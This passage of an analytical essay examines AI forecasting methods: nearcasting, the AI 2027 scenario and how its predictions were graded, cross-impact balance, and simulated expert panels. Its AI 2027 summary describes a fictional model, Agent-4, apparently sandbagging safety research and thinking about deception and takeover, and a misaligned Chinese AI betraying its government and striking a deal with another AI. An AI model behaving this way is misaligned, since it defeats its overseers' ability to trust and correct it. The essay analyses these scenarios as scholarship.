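Even so, it is fairly clear that the parts of the background closest to AI development became outdated within a few years, while the broad economy hardly changed. Spending grew almost fivefold and the time horizon more than 250-fold, but the world economy still grows nowhere near 30% a year. A nearcast written today could probably reuse the growth assumption of 2022, but its author would need to update that year's laws, budgets and AI systems.

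Several of Karnofsky's other assumptions still hold reasonably well. AI still can't fully automate science. Developers still train general-purpose models by rewarding good performance on many tasks, although they now rely more on tests that a computer can score, alongside human judgments. Cotra's definition of the method already allowed for "other metrics of performance", so this is a change of emphasis.

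It is harder to say whether transformative AI is now "knowably" a year away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* reports that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date. The assumption is therefore less fanciful than in 2022, but one company's expectation is weaker than the good reason Magma's leaders have for believing it in the scenario.

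The delay has become the least realistic assumption. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it intends to take as its models improve. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the company's main argument, that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safety measures and others did not. This is hard to reconcile with a safe lead of 6 to 24 months. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it isn't good for responsible companies to slow down when others won't, but he left open that stopping alone might some day be the best way to raise the alarm. Short pauses do happen. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks, though that is far less than six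 months.

This also affects the nearcast's advice. In 2022 Karnofsky wanted Magma, if its systems remained dangerous, to gather evidence of the danger and use it to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. By 2026 he had seen how hard such evidence can be to get. Anthropic had strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of its models helping to make chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In the 2026 post he calls this a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. The case concerned misuse by people, not an AI with its own aims, but the same lack of compelling evidence could leave a real Magma unable to persuade anyone.

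Karnofsky hoped repeated nearcasts would make comparisons like this possible. His view of what people can usefully do has also changed. In 2022 he found it hard to name helpful actions, but in a later interview with Robert Wiblin he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on. This may only reflect the field's growth, and it doesn't show that nearcasting helped anyone choose well.

### Choosing actions and making predictions

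Someone can assume a world much like today's when deciding what to do without believing that the world will stay that way. *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a talk that draws heavily on Karnofsky's analysis, uses a nearcast to judge which kinds of technical safety research are most promising. An action chosen this way may be right even if the scenario is unlikely, because it can do enough good in that scenario to be worth taking.

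The probability of that world still matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that transformative AI will arrive either suddenly, in a world like ours, or gradually, in a world that earlier AI has changed. Preparing to automate safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points in the sudden case and by 0.5 in the gradual one. Writing laws for AI agents would do nothing in the sudden case but lower the risk by 1.5 points in the gradual one. If the sudden case has a probability of 20%, the research lowers the risk by 1.4 points on average and the laws by 1.2, so the research is the better choice even though the sudden case probably won't happen. If the probability is 10%, the laws are better, at 1.35 points to the research's 0.95. Forethought makes the related objection that in practice people often seem poorly placed to help in the sudden case, which would reduce the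 5-point figure as well.

A false background assumption can also support a conclusion if we know in which direction it is wrong. Cotra assumed that companies would race ahead and take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. She didn't think this was necessarily true, but wanted to find out what would happen without stronger precautions. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky assumed that the groups working on the risk from misaligned AI would hardly grow in size or influence, and he still saw a real chance of avoiding disaster. If growth in those groups helps, the chance should be higher in a world where they grow.

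*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* extends Karnofsky's scenario and estimates the probability that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One of its two authors says 25% and the other 56%. Both estimates are conditional on the nearcast's assumptions. A forecast for the actual world would also need the probability that those assumptions hold and an estimate for the cases where they don't. The paper lists the likelihood of the assumptions as a subject for further research. The gap between the two estimates also shows that people can agree on the background and still disagree widely about the outcome.

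The error is more serious when an author assumes that the world will stay much the same after transformative AI arrives. *The future will be weirder than that* criticises plans for animal advocacy in which transformative AI exists but factory farming continues. It argues that either AI progress slows or superintelligent AI changes nearly everything, with no plausible future in between. That is probably too strict, since an old practice might survive a great change in technology if people still wanted it. But an author who predicts this must give reasons, and a nearcast can't provide them because it assumes an unchanged world only until transformative AI arrives.

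## Moving the world forward year by year: AI 2027 and its predecessor

A nearcast keeps the background fixed until transformative AI arrives. An author who expects AI to change the world before then can instead move the background forward in small steps. The author writes what happens over the next few months, asks how each company and government would respond, updates the background, and repeats. The minimal-change rule still applies at every step, since anything new needs a cause in the period before, but after twenty steps the world may look nothing like today's.

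Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, used this method in 2021 for *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given while he wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He had meant to go on until AI matched and then surpassed people, but he "chickened out", as he put it when AI Futures Project announced its own scenario four years later. He left out the hardest years, in which AI would have begun to change everything else in the story.

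The new scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), covers those years. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to keep up.

### How the authors built the scenario

The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on it. The team also published separate forecasts of when AI would match the best programmers, how quickly it would improve after that, and what goals it might have.

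For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, it forecasts that AI will speed up AI research so much that those trends would underestimate progress. It measures this speed-up with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and about 50 in September 2027.

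The authors dated each later milestone by estimating how long people alone would need to reach it by improving software, then shortening that time to account for AI's help. For example, if people would need five years and AI makes research 20 times faster during that step, the step takes three months. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over all the intellectual work of AI research in August, and is far better than the best humans at every such task by December. The authors thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year for AGI. Their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought it more likely than not that AGI would take longer than in the scenario.

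Relations between states develop in the same way. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Its leaders start merging the country's AI companies and plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. They think they can do this only once, so they have a reason to wait for a better model. They steal one, Agent-2, in February 2027. By that autumn DeepCent is only two months behind, and this gap becomes the main argument in Washington against slowing down.

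A scenario that started in October 2027 would have had to assume the gap. AI 2027 traces it to a cause, and that cause to an earlier one, which comes close to what Lebow requires of a plausible structural change.

### One vote and two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers begin to suspect that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been putting some effort into doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover more often than its tasks would explain, though none of this is proof. An employee leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company.

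The committee's decision is the branch point, where the story splits in two. In one version, the committee lets OpenBrain continue at nearly full speed with more safety training and monitoring. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview about the authors' work, describe the endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The authors recommend neither, though they think slowing down is the better choice. AI 2040, published a year later, sets out what they would recommend.

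A 6–4 vote is a good event to vary in a counterfactual scenario because a small change to it can lead to a very different world. If one person had voted the other way, the vote would have been tied.

| What changes | What happens in the slowdown ending | Does it follow from the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| System design | OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. By January 2028 it has an aligned successor, meaning one that really has the goals its makers intended | The attempt does. Its success within about three months is an added assumption |
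| Control of compute | In November 2027 the President shuts down the AGI projects of five other American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50% | Partly. The vote creates the need, but the President and the companies have to agree |
| Oversight | Several dozen outside researchers join. The committee takes in executives from the merged companies, and its members can read everyone's conversations with the AI | The outside researchers do. The committee existed before the vote, and its new members come with the merger |
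| The bargain with China | Talks fail in December 2027. In July 2028 China's AI secretly offers to betray its own government, and the two countries' AIs work out a treaty | No. It needs several further events |

AI 2027 carefully works out how the vote slows OpenBrain's research. Agent-4 could make research 70 times faster, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster, so OpenBrain has lost its lead by December. A less careful scenario might have let the United States slow down and still stay ahead.

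OpenBrain's recovery depends heavily on the merger, which gives it half the world's AI compute, five times as much as China has. By February 2028 its AI makes research 200 times faster, while DeepCent's makes it 150 times faster. Without the merger, OpenBrain would have had about twice as much compute as China and might never have caught up. The merger is a separate assumption from the committee's vote for caution, because a committee could easily vote that way under a President who would not force five companies to give up their work.

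Success in making AI safe is a different sort of addition. Whether researchers could align such a system in a few months is a fact about the technology that the vote cannot change. The race ending doesn't show whether they could, because nobody in it tries the same approach. The optimistic answer is therefore consistent with that ending, but the authors still had to choose it.

The treaty requires the most additional assumptions. DeepCent's AI must be misaligned, with goals its makers did not intend, while OpenBrain's must not be. The two AIs must be able to make a binding agreement, which they do by designing chips that run only an AI built to enforce it. Both governments must also accept those chips. The vote contributes only indirectly, by making it possible for the American AI to be trustworthy. The earlier talks had failed for political reasons, and afterwards the President chose to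 try to win outright.

The race ending of *AI 2027* was written without aiming at any particular outcome. The slowdown ending was written afterwards to show how people might stay in control, and *AI 2027* notes that this was harder because it meant trying to reach a good outcome from a bad situation. Comparing the endings therefore doesn't measure the effect of the vote. Suppose, as an invented example, that the safety research has a 50% chance of succeeding in time, the merger has a 60% chance of going through, and the bargain has a 50% chance of holding. The vote then leads to the good ending 15% of the time. It could still be the right decision, since the alternative might be worse, but a reader who skips the steps between the vote and the treaty will greatly overestimate the vote's effect.

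The slowdown also delays superintelligence by only four months compared with the race ending, to April 2028, so the outcome depends much more on what people do with the delay than on its length.

### The record of the 2021 scenario

*What 2026 Looks Like* is old enough to check against events. Its author, Kokotajlo, and his colleagues credit it with predicting four developments more than a year before ChatGPT appeared: the rise of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning; the use of more compute when a model answers; training runs costing $100 million; and sweeping American controls on chip exports. In the same passage, they concede that he got many things wrong.

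Some of his technical predictions were too cautious. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. His social predictions went too far. He thought AI would make propaganda and censorship much more powerful and that the internet would split into separate political territories. An AI 2027 co-author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. However, his political prediction about export controls was a good one.

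### The record of AI 2027 so far

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means reality moved half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65 and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

The grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to group the predictions by subject before averaging, so that compute would not dominate, and this gives 58 to 66%. That seems reasonable because they were mainly uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of compute, although they chose the method and graded their own work.

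In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and got roughly 70 to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. The increase does not show that AI progress sped up by that much, because the team also changed the list of predictions. It dropped some of the compute predictions and the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and began estimating the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately.

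| Subject | In the scenario | What the authors later found |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | About October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
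| China starts merging its AI companies | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by summer 2026 |
| Security against criminal gangs and disloyal employees | In place by mid-2026 | Probably not |

Even a measured quantity can be difficult to grade. The time horizon for coding at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace in AI Futures Project's model of the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it first published, which contained an error. The multiplier for AI research is harder to grade because nobody measures it directly. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while Anthropic's staff later reported that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. AI Futures Project judged the multiplier to be behind schedule mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

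*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent check from the autumn of 2025, was more favorable. It found reality "roughly one month behind the scenario", with every prediction for August essentially fulfilled by the end of September. But AI 2027 came out in early April, so a delay of one month is a fifth or more of the time covered. Predictions made in April about August are also an easy test. Neither this check nor the February grading covers the part of the scenario that matters most, in which AI takes over its own development.

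The authors use the grade to adjust their dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This makes sense for the technology but not for the whole story, because some background events, such as American elections, have fixed dates. The committee's vote comes 30 months after the scenario was published. At 75% of the pace, it would fall around August 2028, in the middle of a presidential campaign. At 65%, it would fall around February 2029, a few weeks after the next president takes office. Anyone who stretches the scenario has to rewrite the politics for each new date, including who appoints the officials on the committee.

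### Did the background do worse than the technology?

So far it seems to have done somewhat worse, though there are few cases to judge from. The technical predictions in AI 2027 mostly came true late. The authors consider the scenario very close to reality for early 2026, when it has AI automating much of the coding at OpenBrain. They regard their mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. They call public concern their largest error. In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027, but the survey they track had shown no movement towards this by the summer of 2026. They suspect they chose a poor measure, since people clearly talk about AI more than they did a year earlier.

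Some background predictions were roughly right. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. The authors still think 12% is a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute, and by one measure Chinese models were about four months behind, close to the six months in the scenario. These predictions all concern quantities that follow a trend. The merger of China's AI companies depended on a decision by a few people, and no trend could have shown when they would make it. The American export controls also depended on a decision, and Kokotajlo foresaw them, so decisions can sometimes be predicted. But if a technical trend runs at 75% of the expected speed, the predicted events happen later, whereas a merger that never happens can remove part of the plot.

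Two of the misses matter a lot for the branch point. The opponents of a slowdown argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. In the scenario, DeepCent is that close partly because of the merger and partly because of theft. If China's companies stay separate, the gap may be wider and a vote for a slowdown easier to win. The shorter lead among American companies would make a slowdown harder. OpenBrain can hesitate partly because its domestic competitors are months behind. If two or three companies were level, the same 6–4 vote inside one of them would not slow anything down, and the President would have no obvious leader to give the others' compute to.

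### The case for writing it all out

AI 2027 gives two reasons for being specific. Writing the whole story makes its authors notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and concrete predictions let everyone see later who was right. A general claim that AI might soon automate AI research and that governments would struggle to respond would have been safer, but it would have been much harder to grade and would not have allowed a table like the one above.

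*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), also from AI Futures Project, turns the first reason into a test for policies. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The paper argues that many proposals fail this test. For example, the scenario may require a government to act against its own interests, or the proposal may leave out the difficult part.

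The treaty talks in *AI 2027* are a good example of the detail that a scenario needs and a policy paper could leave out. If the United States and China are to agree to a verified pause, the scenario has to describe what the inspectors do. Switching the chips off is the easiest thing to check, but it is extremely expensive, and each side would suspect the other of keeping a few hidden. A secret data centre with 5% of the old compute could do research at roughly 5% of the old speed. That may be tolerable for a while, but over the years it would favour whichever country was better at smuggling. Devices that monitor each chip would let useful work continue, but both countries would need to help design them and supervise their installation. In the December talks, the engineers think this could work but the politicians don't trust it, so nothing happens.

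### What the detail costs

Every added detail is another step that could fail, so Lebow's warning about long chains of events applies here even if each step is likely. If a scenario has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance (0.9^20). For some of these steps 90% is a high estimate, since a 6–4 vote could easily have gone the other way.

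This figure is less damaging than it looks, because hardly anyone needs every step to happen. Kokotajlo hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". If the ending depends on only five of the 20 steps, their combined chance is 59%. Some steps also have substitutes. China might fail to steal Agent-2, for example, but catch up through its own research. Readers need to know which steps the ending depends on, but this is often hard to tell from a continuous narrative, which describes decisive events and incidental details in the same way.

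Adding detail to an outcome can also make it seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Tetlock and Lebow demonstrated this with specialists in a series of experiments published in 2001. In one experiment, specialists looked back at the Cuban missile crisis and judged, day by day, how likely it had been to end peacefully or in more violence. Some judged the violent endings as a single group. Others first had to break that group down, for example into fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread, and into conventional and nuclear war.

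Dividing a set of outcomes into parts should not change its total probability. Yet the specialists who considered the parts separately gave the violent endings a higher total probability, and their estimates for all the possible outcomes could add up to more than 100%. Those who were more comfortable with ambiguity were the most affected, which is awkward for advocates of scenarios because one would expect those specialists to be good at imagining alternatives.

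The exercise also did some good, because people who know how a crisis ended tend to think it could hardly have ended otherwise, and imagining the alternatives weakens that belief. A detailed scenario may similarly help readers who had never taken fast AI progress seriously. But the experiments can't show how much such readers should change their estimates, and nothing limits the effect to the right amount. An equally vivid story about a long stall in AI research would probably have made them think a stall was more likely.

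AI 2027 has two detailed endings, which can easily lead readers to think the future must resemble one of them. To check for this, a reader can write down a probability for each ending, one for the vote never taking place because progress is slower or China is further behind, and one for everything else. If the total is above 100%, at least one of the probabilities is too high.

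## Testing whether the parts of a scenario fit together

A year-by-year story such as AI 2027 follows one or two futures in detail, with each event checked against the events before it. Other writers list factors, such as regulation and relations between countries, give each factor a few possible states, and look for combinations of states that could occur together. Someone writing a counterfactual scenario can use this second method to change one factor and see whether the others still fit. If they don't, the scenario has to change them too.

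Experts can't check every scenario because there are too many combinations. In the study by Kilian and colleagues, 14 features allow about 15 million scenarios, but there are only about a thousand pairs of values from different features, few enough for a group of experts to discuss. In both morphological analysis and cross-impact balance, experts therefore judge pairs of values instead of whole scenarios.

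### Removing pairs that cannot coexist

Morphological analysis starts with a table in which each column lists the possible states of one factor. A scenario takes one state from every column. In an example from *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022), seven factors with six states each produce 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs of states. Analysts judge whether the two states in each pair could occur in the same world, then discard every combination that contains a rejected pair. Ritchey reports that this typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

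Ritchey allows three grounds for rejecting a pair of states. The two states may contradict each other logically, as "no country has advanced AI" and "China leads in advanced AI" do. They may be logically compatible but very implausible together, such as a worldwide halt in chip production and fast growth in compute. Or analysts may leave out a pair because they consider it unacceptable, which Ritchey permits only if they do so carefully and label the exclusion clearly. He also warns against rejecting pairs too quickly, because some combinations that look strange turn out to be discoveries.

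*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which imagines future civilisations whose technology astronomers might detect from far away, shows the procedure on a small scale. It has three global factors: economy, politics and society. A language model supplied arguments about each of the 20 pairs of factor values, and people then scored each pair's consistency from 0 (none) to 3 (high). They rejected the eight pairs that scored 0 or 1, which left three scenarios.

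Checking pairs misses conflicts that appear only among three or more parts. A developer might be able to afford any two of more chips, more researchers and a year without new products, but not all three. The judgments also have no direction, as Ritchey points out, because analysts only ask whether two states can coexist. A cap on compute and a race between the United States and China could coexist for a while, so the pair may well pass the check. But the check doesn't show whether the race would destroy the cap, which is closer to what Goodman meant by asking whether a fact is cotenable with a supposition.

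### Scoring how conditions support one another

Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, adds the direction and strength of each influence between factors. Experts score how much each state of each factor promotes or hinders every state of every other factor, often on a scale from −3 to +3. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, where the method originated, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as its typical uses.

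Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, set out the calculation that follows. Let z be a scenario, and let zᵢ be the state that factor i has in it. The support for state l of factor j is

θⱼ(l) = Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), summed over every factor i except j

where Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the experts' score for the influence of factor i, in its present state, on state l of factor j. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l of that factor,

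θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)

In words, every factor must already be in the state that the other factors support most. Ties count as consistent.

An analyst can start from an inconsistent scenario, calculate the support score for every state, and move each factor to its best-supported state. These moves change the scores, so the analyst recalculates them and moves the factors again until no factor changes state or the same series of scenarios starts to repeat. In the standard version, all factors move at once. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, moves one factor at a time, starting with the one whose current state scores furthest below its best alternative.

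### A worked example

The following example and its scores are invented. It has three factors with two states each. Compute either keeps growing or is capped, AI regulation is either voluntary or binding, and the United States and China are either in a race or have an agreement. Each cell gives the score for the first state and then for the second.

| Influence of | On compute (grows, capped) | On regulation (voluntary, binding) | On relations (race, agreement) |
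|---|---|---|---|
| Growing compute | – | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Capped compute | – | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Voluntary rules | +1, −1 | – | +1, −1 |
| Binding rules | −1, +1 | – | 0, 0 |
| Race | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | – |
| Agreement | −2, +2 | −2, +2 | – |

The scores reflect a view of politics in which a race strongly favors growing compute and voluntary rules, because neither country wants to hold back its own developers. In this view, growing compute somewhat favors binding rules because more powerful AI worries people.

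The first scenario to test is the status quo, with growing compute, voluntary rules and a race. Voluntary rules and the race give compute growth a score of 1 + 2 = 3 and a cap −3, so compute keeps growing. Growing compute and the race give voluntary rules −1 + 2 = 1 and binding rules −1, so regulation stays voluntary. Growing compute and voluntary rules give a race 1 + 1 = 2 and an agreement −2, so the race continues. The status quo is consistent because each factor is in the state that the other two support.

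Now suppose that we follow the minimal-change rule and cap compute while leaving everything else the same. Under regulation, voluntary rules still score highest, by 2 to −2, and the options for relations are tied at zero. But growth in compute still scores 3 and the cap −3, because the cap doesn't change any of the forces acting on compute. At the next step, the cap disappears and the status quo returns.

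The table below gives the result for all eight combinations. "Negotiated cap" means capped compute, binding rules and an agreement. When two states tie, the factor keeps its current state.

| Starting combination | Factors out of place | All factors move at once | One factor moves at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows, voluntary, race | None | Status quo | Status quo |
| Grows, voluntary, agreement | All three | Never settles | Negotiated cap |
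| Grows, binding, race | Regulation | Status quo | Status quo |
| Grows, binding, agreement | Compute, relations | Never settles | Negotiated cap |
| Capped, voluntary, race | Compute | Status quo | Status quo |
| Capped, voluntary, agreement | Regulation | Negotiated cap | Negotiated cap |
| Capped, binding, race | All three | Never settles | Status quo |
| Capped, binding, agreement | None | Negotiated cap | Negotiated cap |

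Only the status quo and the negotiated cap are consistent. Given these scores, a cap on compute lasts if binding rules and an agreement come with it, so an author who wants a lasting cap has to assume all three together, as AI 2040 does. An author who imposes the cap alone, as an intervention in Pearl's sense, needs something outside the three factors to hold it in place.

The last column also suggests that whether there is a race or an agreement has the most influence. If one factor moves at a time, every combination that begins with a race ends in the status quo, and every combination that begins with an agreement ends in the negotiated cap. For example, adding only an agreement to the status quo makes regulation binding, and compute is then capped. If all the factors move at once, however, the agreement collapses in the same step that regulation becomes binding and compute is capped. The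 next step reverses all three changes, and the cycle repeats forever. The order of moves therefore affects what happens to a treaty signed today, though it doesn't change which scenarios are consistent.

### How one score can change the verdict

Suppose another expert thinks that a race favors voluntary rules only slightly, because a government in a race also wants control over a dangerous technology. She changes the race's scores on regulation from +2 and −2 to +0.5 and −0.5 and leaves everything else unchanged.

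In the status quo, voluntary rules now score −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and binding rules score +0.5. Regulation therefore shifts to binding rules, and the status quo is no longer consistent. Growing compute, binding rules and a continuing race now form a consistent scenario. Compute still scores +1 in favor of growth, regulation +0.5 in favor of binding rules, and relations +1 in favor of a race. The negotiated cap also remains consistent.

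Binding rules cannot last in a race while compute grows if the score is above 1, but they replace voluntary rules if it is below 1. Whether a legislator should expect a binding law to survive the race therefore depends on whether an expert wrote down 2 or 0.5, and nobody could determine by measurement which score is right.

Analysts can at least report how fragile the result is. In Ross and Ross's model, every score has a confidence level, and the computer repeatedly draws new scores around the original ones. The standard deviation is 0.2 when the expert is very confident in a score and 1.5 when the expert is very uncertain. If the expert is very uncertain about the score of 2 in the invented example, it falls below 1 in about a quarter of the draws (assuming a normal distribution, with the matching −2 moving in step). If the expert is very confident, it practically never does. But the confidence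 levels are also judgments, and a confident expert can be wrong.

Real events can sometimes help test the scores. By late 2026 the European Union and California had laws for developers of the most capable models, while compute was growing and the rivalry with China continued. This looks like the combination that the original scores exclude, but that depends on what "binding" means. If it means any enforceable law, these laws are evidence against the original scores. If it means rules strict enough to slow the growth of compute, as the matrix suggests, the laws of 2026 may not qualify. Ritchey sees an advantage in comparing conditions in pairs because it soon exposes poorly defined ones, and he calls this "garbage detection".

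### How CFG and the British government chose their scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis for the five scenarios it published in July 2025. It narrowed 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows how to align very capable systems, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, China and the EU, have a binding agreement to restrict AI development. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. CFG then rejected certain pairs and triplets of answers. Each rejected pair ruled out 128 combinations, and each rejected triplet ruled out 64. CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, which it then revised with help from 20 outside experts.

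CFG explains four of its exclusions, and two of them have little to do with consistency. It left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) aren't misused on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. It also left out scenarios in which nobody has solved alignment but AI can't automate research, because alignment would be a less pressing problem there. Both choices are reasonable in a set of scenarios meant to prepare officials for trouble. But the omission of the open-weight scenarios doesn't show that they are impossible, and CFG doesn't call them unlikely.

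The other two exclusions are open to doubt. CFG removed an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would hardly treat AI as a security priority without very fast progress. Yet governments raced to build nuclear weapons, which couldn't improve themselves. CFG also removed worlds without an international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese front-runner would arguably satisfy both. The exclusion therefore also removes a future that American and European officials might want to consider.

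CFG tried to choose factors that don't cause one another, so that each would add something new. This is hard to do. Leaving out the arms race, for example, assumes that automated research causes governments to race. The nine factors also don't include growth in compute or some of its possible causes, such as a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan or a global economic crisis. CFG added compute afterwards, giving it a different path in each scenario instead of holding it fixed. The largest training run starts out growing 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest, and CFG adjusted these rates for events such as an invasion of Taiwan or a major AI accident.

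The British government used a similar procedure for its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Its Government Office for Science (GO-Science) chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. After testing the outcomes against one another, it kept 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. It separates job losses from AI adoption, making six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. The five new scenarios are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

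Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest score for capability but have little else in common. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on compute, data and current methods, and defences against misuse mostly keep up. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. Businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, Chinese suppliers gain ground, and attackers outpace defenders. The supposition "AI progress slows" is therefore as ambiguous as "compute stops growing".

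The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that capable AI could see limited adoption if access were restricted or if laws and habits hindered its use, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. Officials planning for unemployment should probably add such a case themselves. GO-Science also deliberately holds British policy fixed so that departments can insert their own proposals and compare the results. This is useful for testing a policy, but it makes the scenarios less suitable as forecasts, because a real government would react.

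### Language models as the expert panel

Cross-impact balance needs many scores. Ross and Ross describe Germany's energy transition up to 2050 using 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores, each with its own confidence level. They had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts in subjects such as policy, technology and public behaviour, and instructed the experts to argue and not to agree too soon. They then ran the matrix of scores 10,000 times with random disturbances, and another simulated panel chose one pathway from the results.

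The main attraction is speed, since Ross and Ross say that a new set of scenarios takes days instead of months. Anyone can also read the discussion behind a score in transcripts of more than 250,000 words, and an author could rerun the panel after a new law or treaty. But Ross and Ross did not compare the model's scores with human experts' scores. And because one model played all five people, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent specialists. An error in the model about, say, how voters respond to climate policy may affect all five sets of answers.

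A different kind of simulated panel has passed some tests. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) use panels of five simulated experts to imitate the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates independently, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and revise. In the most direct test, a panel saw how well various AI agents had done on a set of cybersecurity tasks and estimated the success rate of an agent whose result was hidden. This test used a single round, without revisions.

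| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between estimated and measured success rates, for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 on three benchmarks | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Average error of those estimates | 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points |
| Average error from simply guessing the mean of the other results | 12.3 to 20.0 percentage points |
| Correlation on two of the benchmarks without the names of the agents or a description of the tasks | −0.22 and −0.40 |
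| Share of measured rates that fell within the simulated experts' stated ranges | 39% to 80%, depending on the benchmark |

The point estimates are impressive, but the stated ranges are a poor guide to how wrong the estimates might be. Most of the accuracy came from information identifying each AI agent. That makes sense for this task because the model can use data on similar agents, but there is no record of how similar treaties between AI superpowers turned out.

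Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on melting ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most where every panel was least certain, particularly in long-range projections and in counts with no natural upper limit. One persistent gap in a study of ransomware arose because the instructions didn't make clear which conditions the experts should take as given. The estimates became consistent once the researchers clarified the instructions.

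None of these tests covers the scores in a cross-impact matrix. A score such as "a race supports voluntary rules by +2" summarizes how politics works and can't be measured the way an agent's success rate can. If language models do well on questions about measurable quantities, that is some reason to try them on these scores, but for now their scores are best treated as a quick first draft. If several models and a few human specialists fill in the same matrix separately, an author can find the scores they disagree on and check whether any of those disagreements would change the verdict.

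### Consistency and probability

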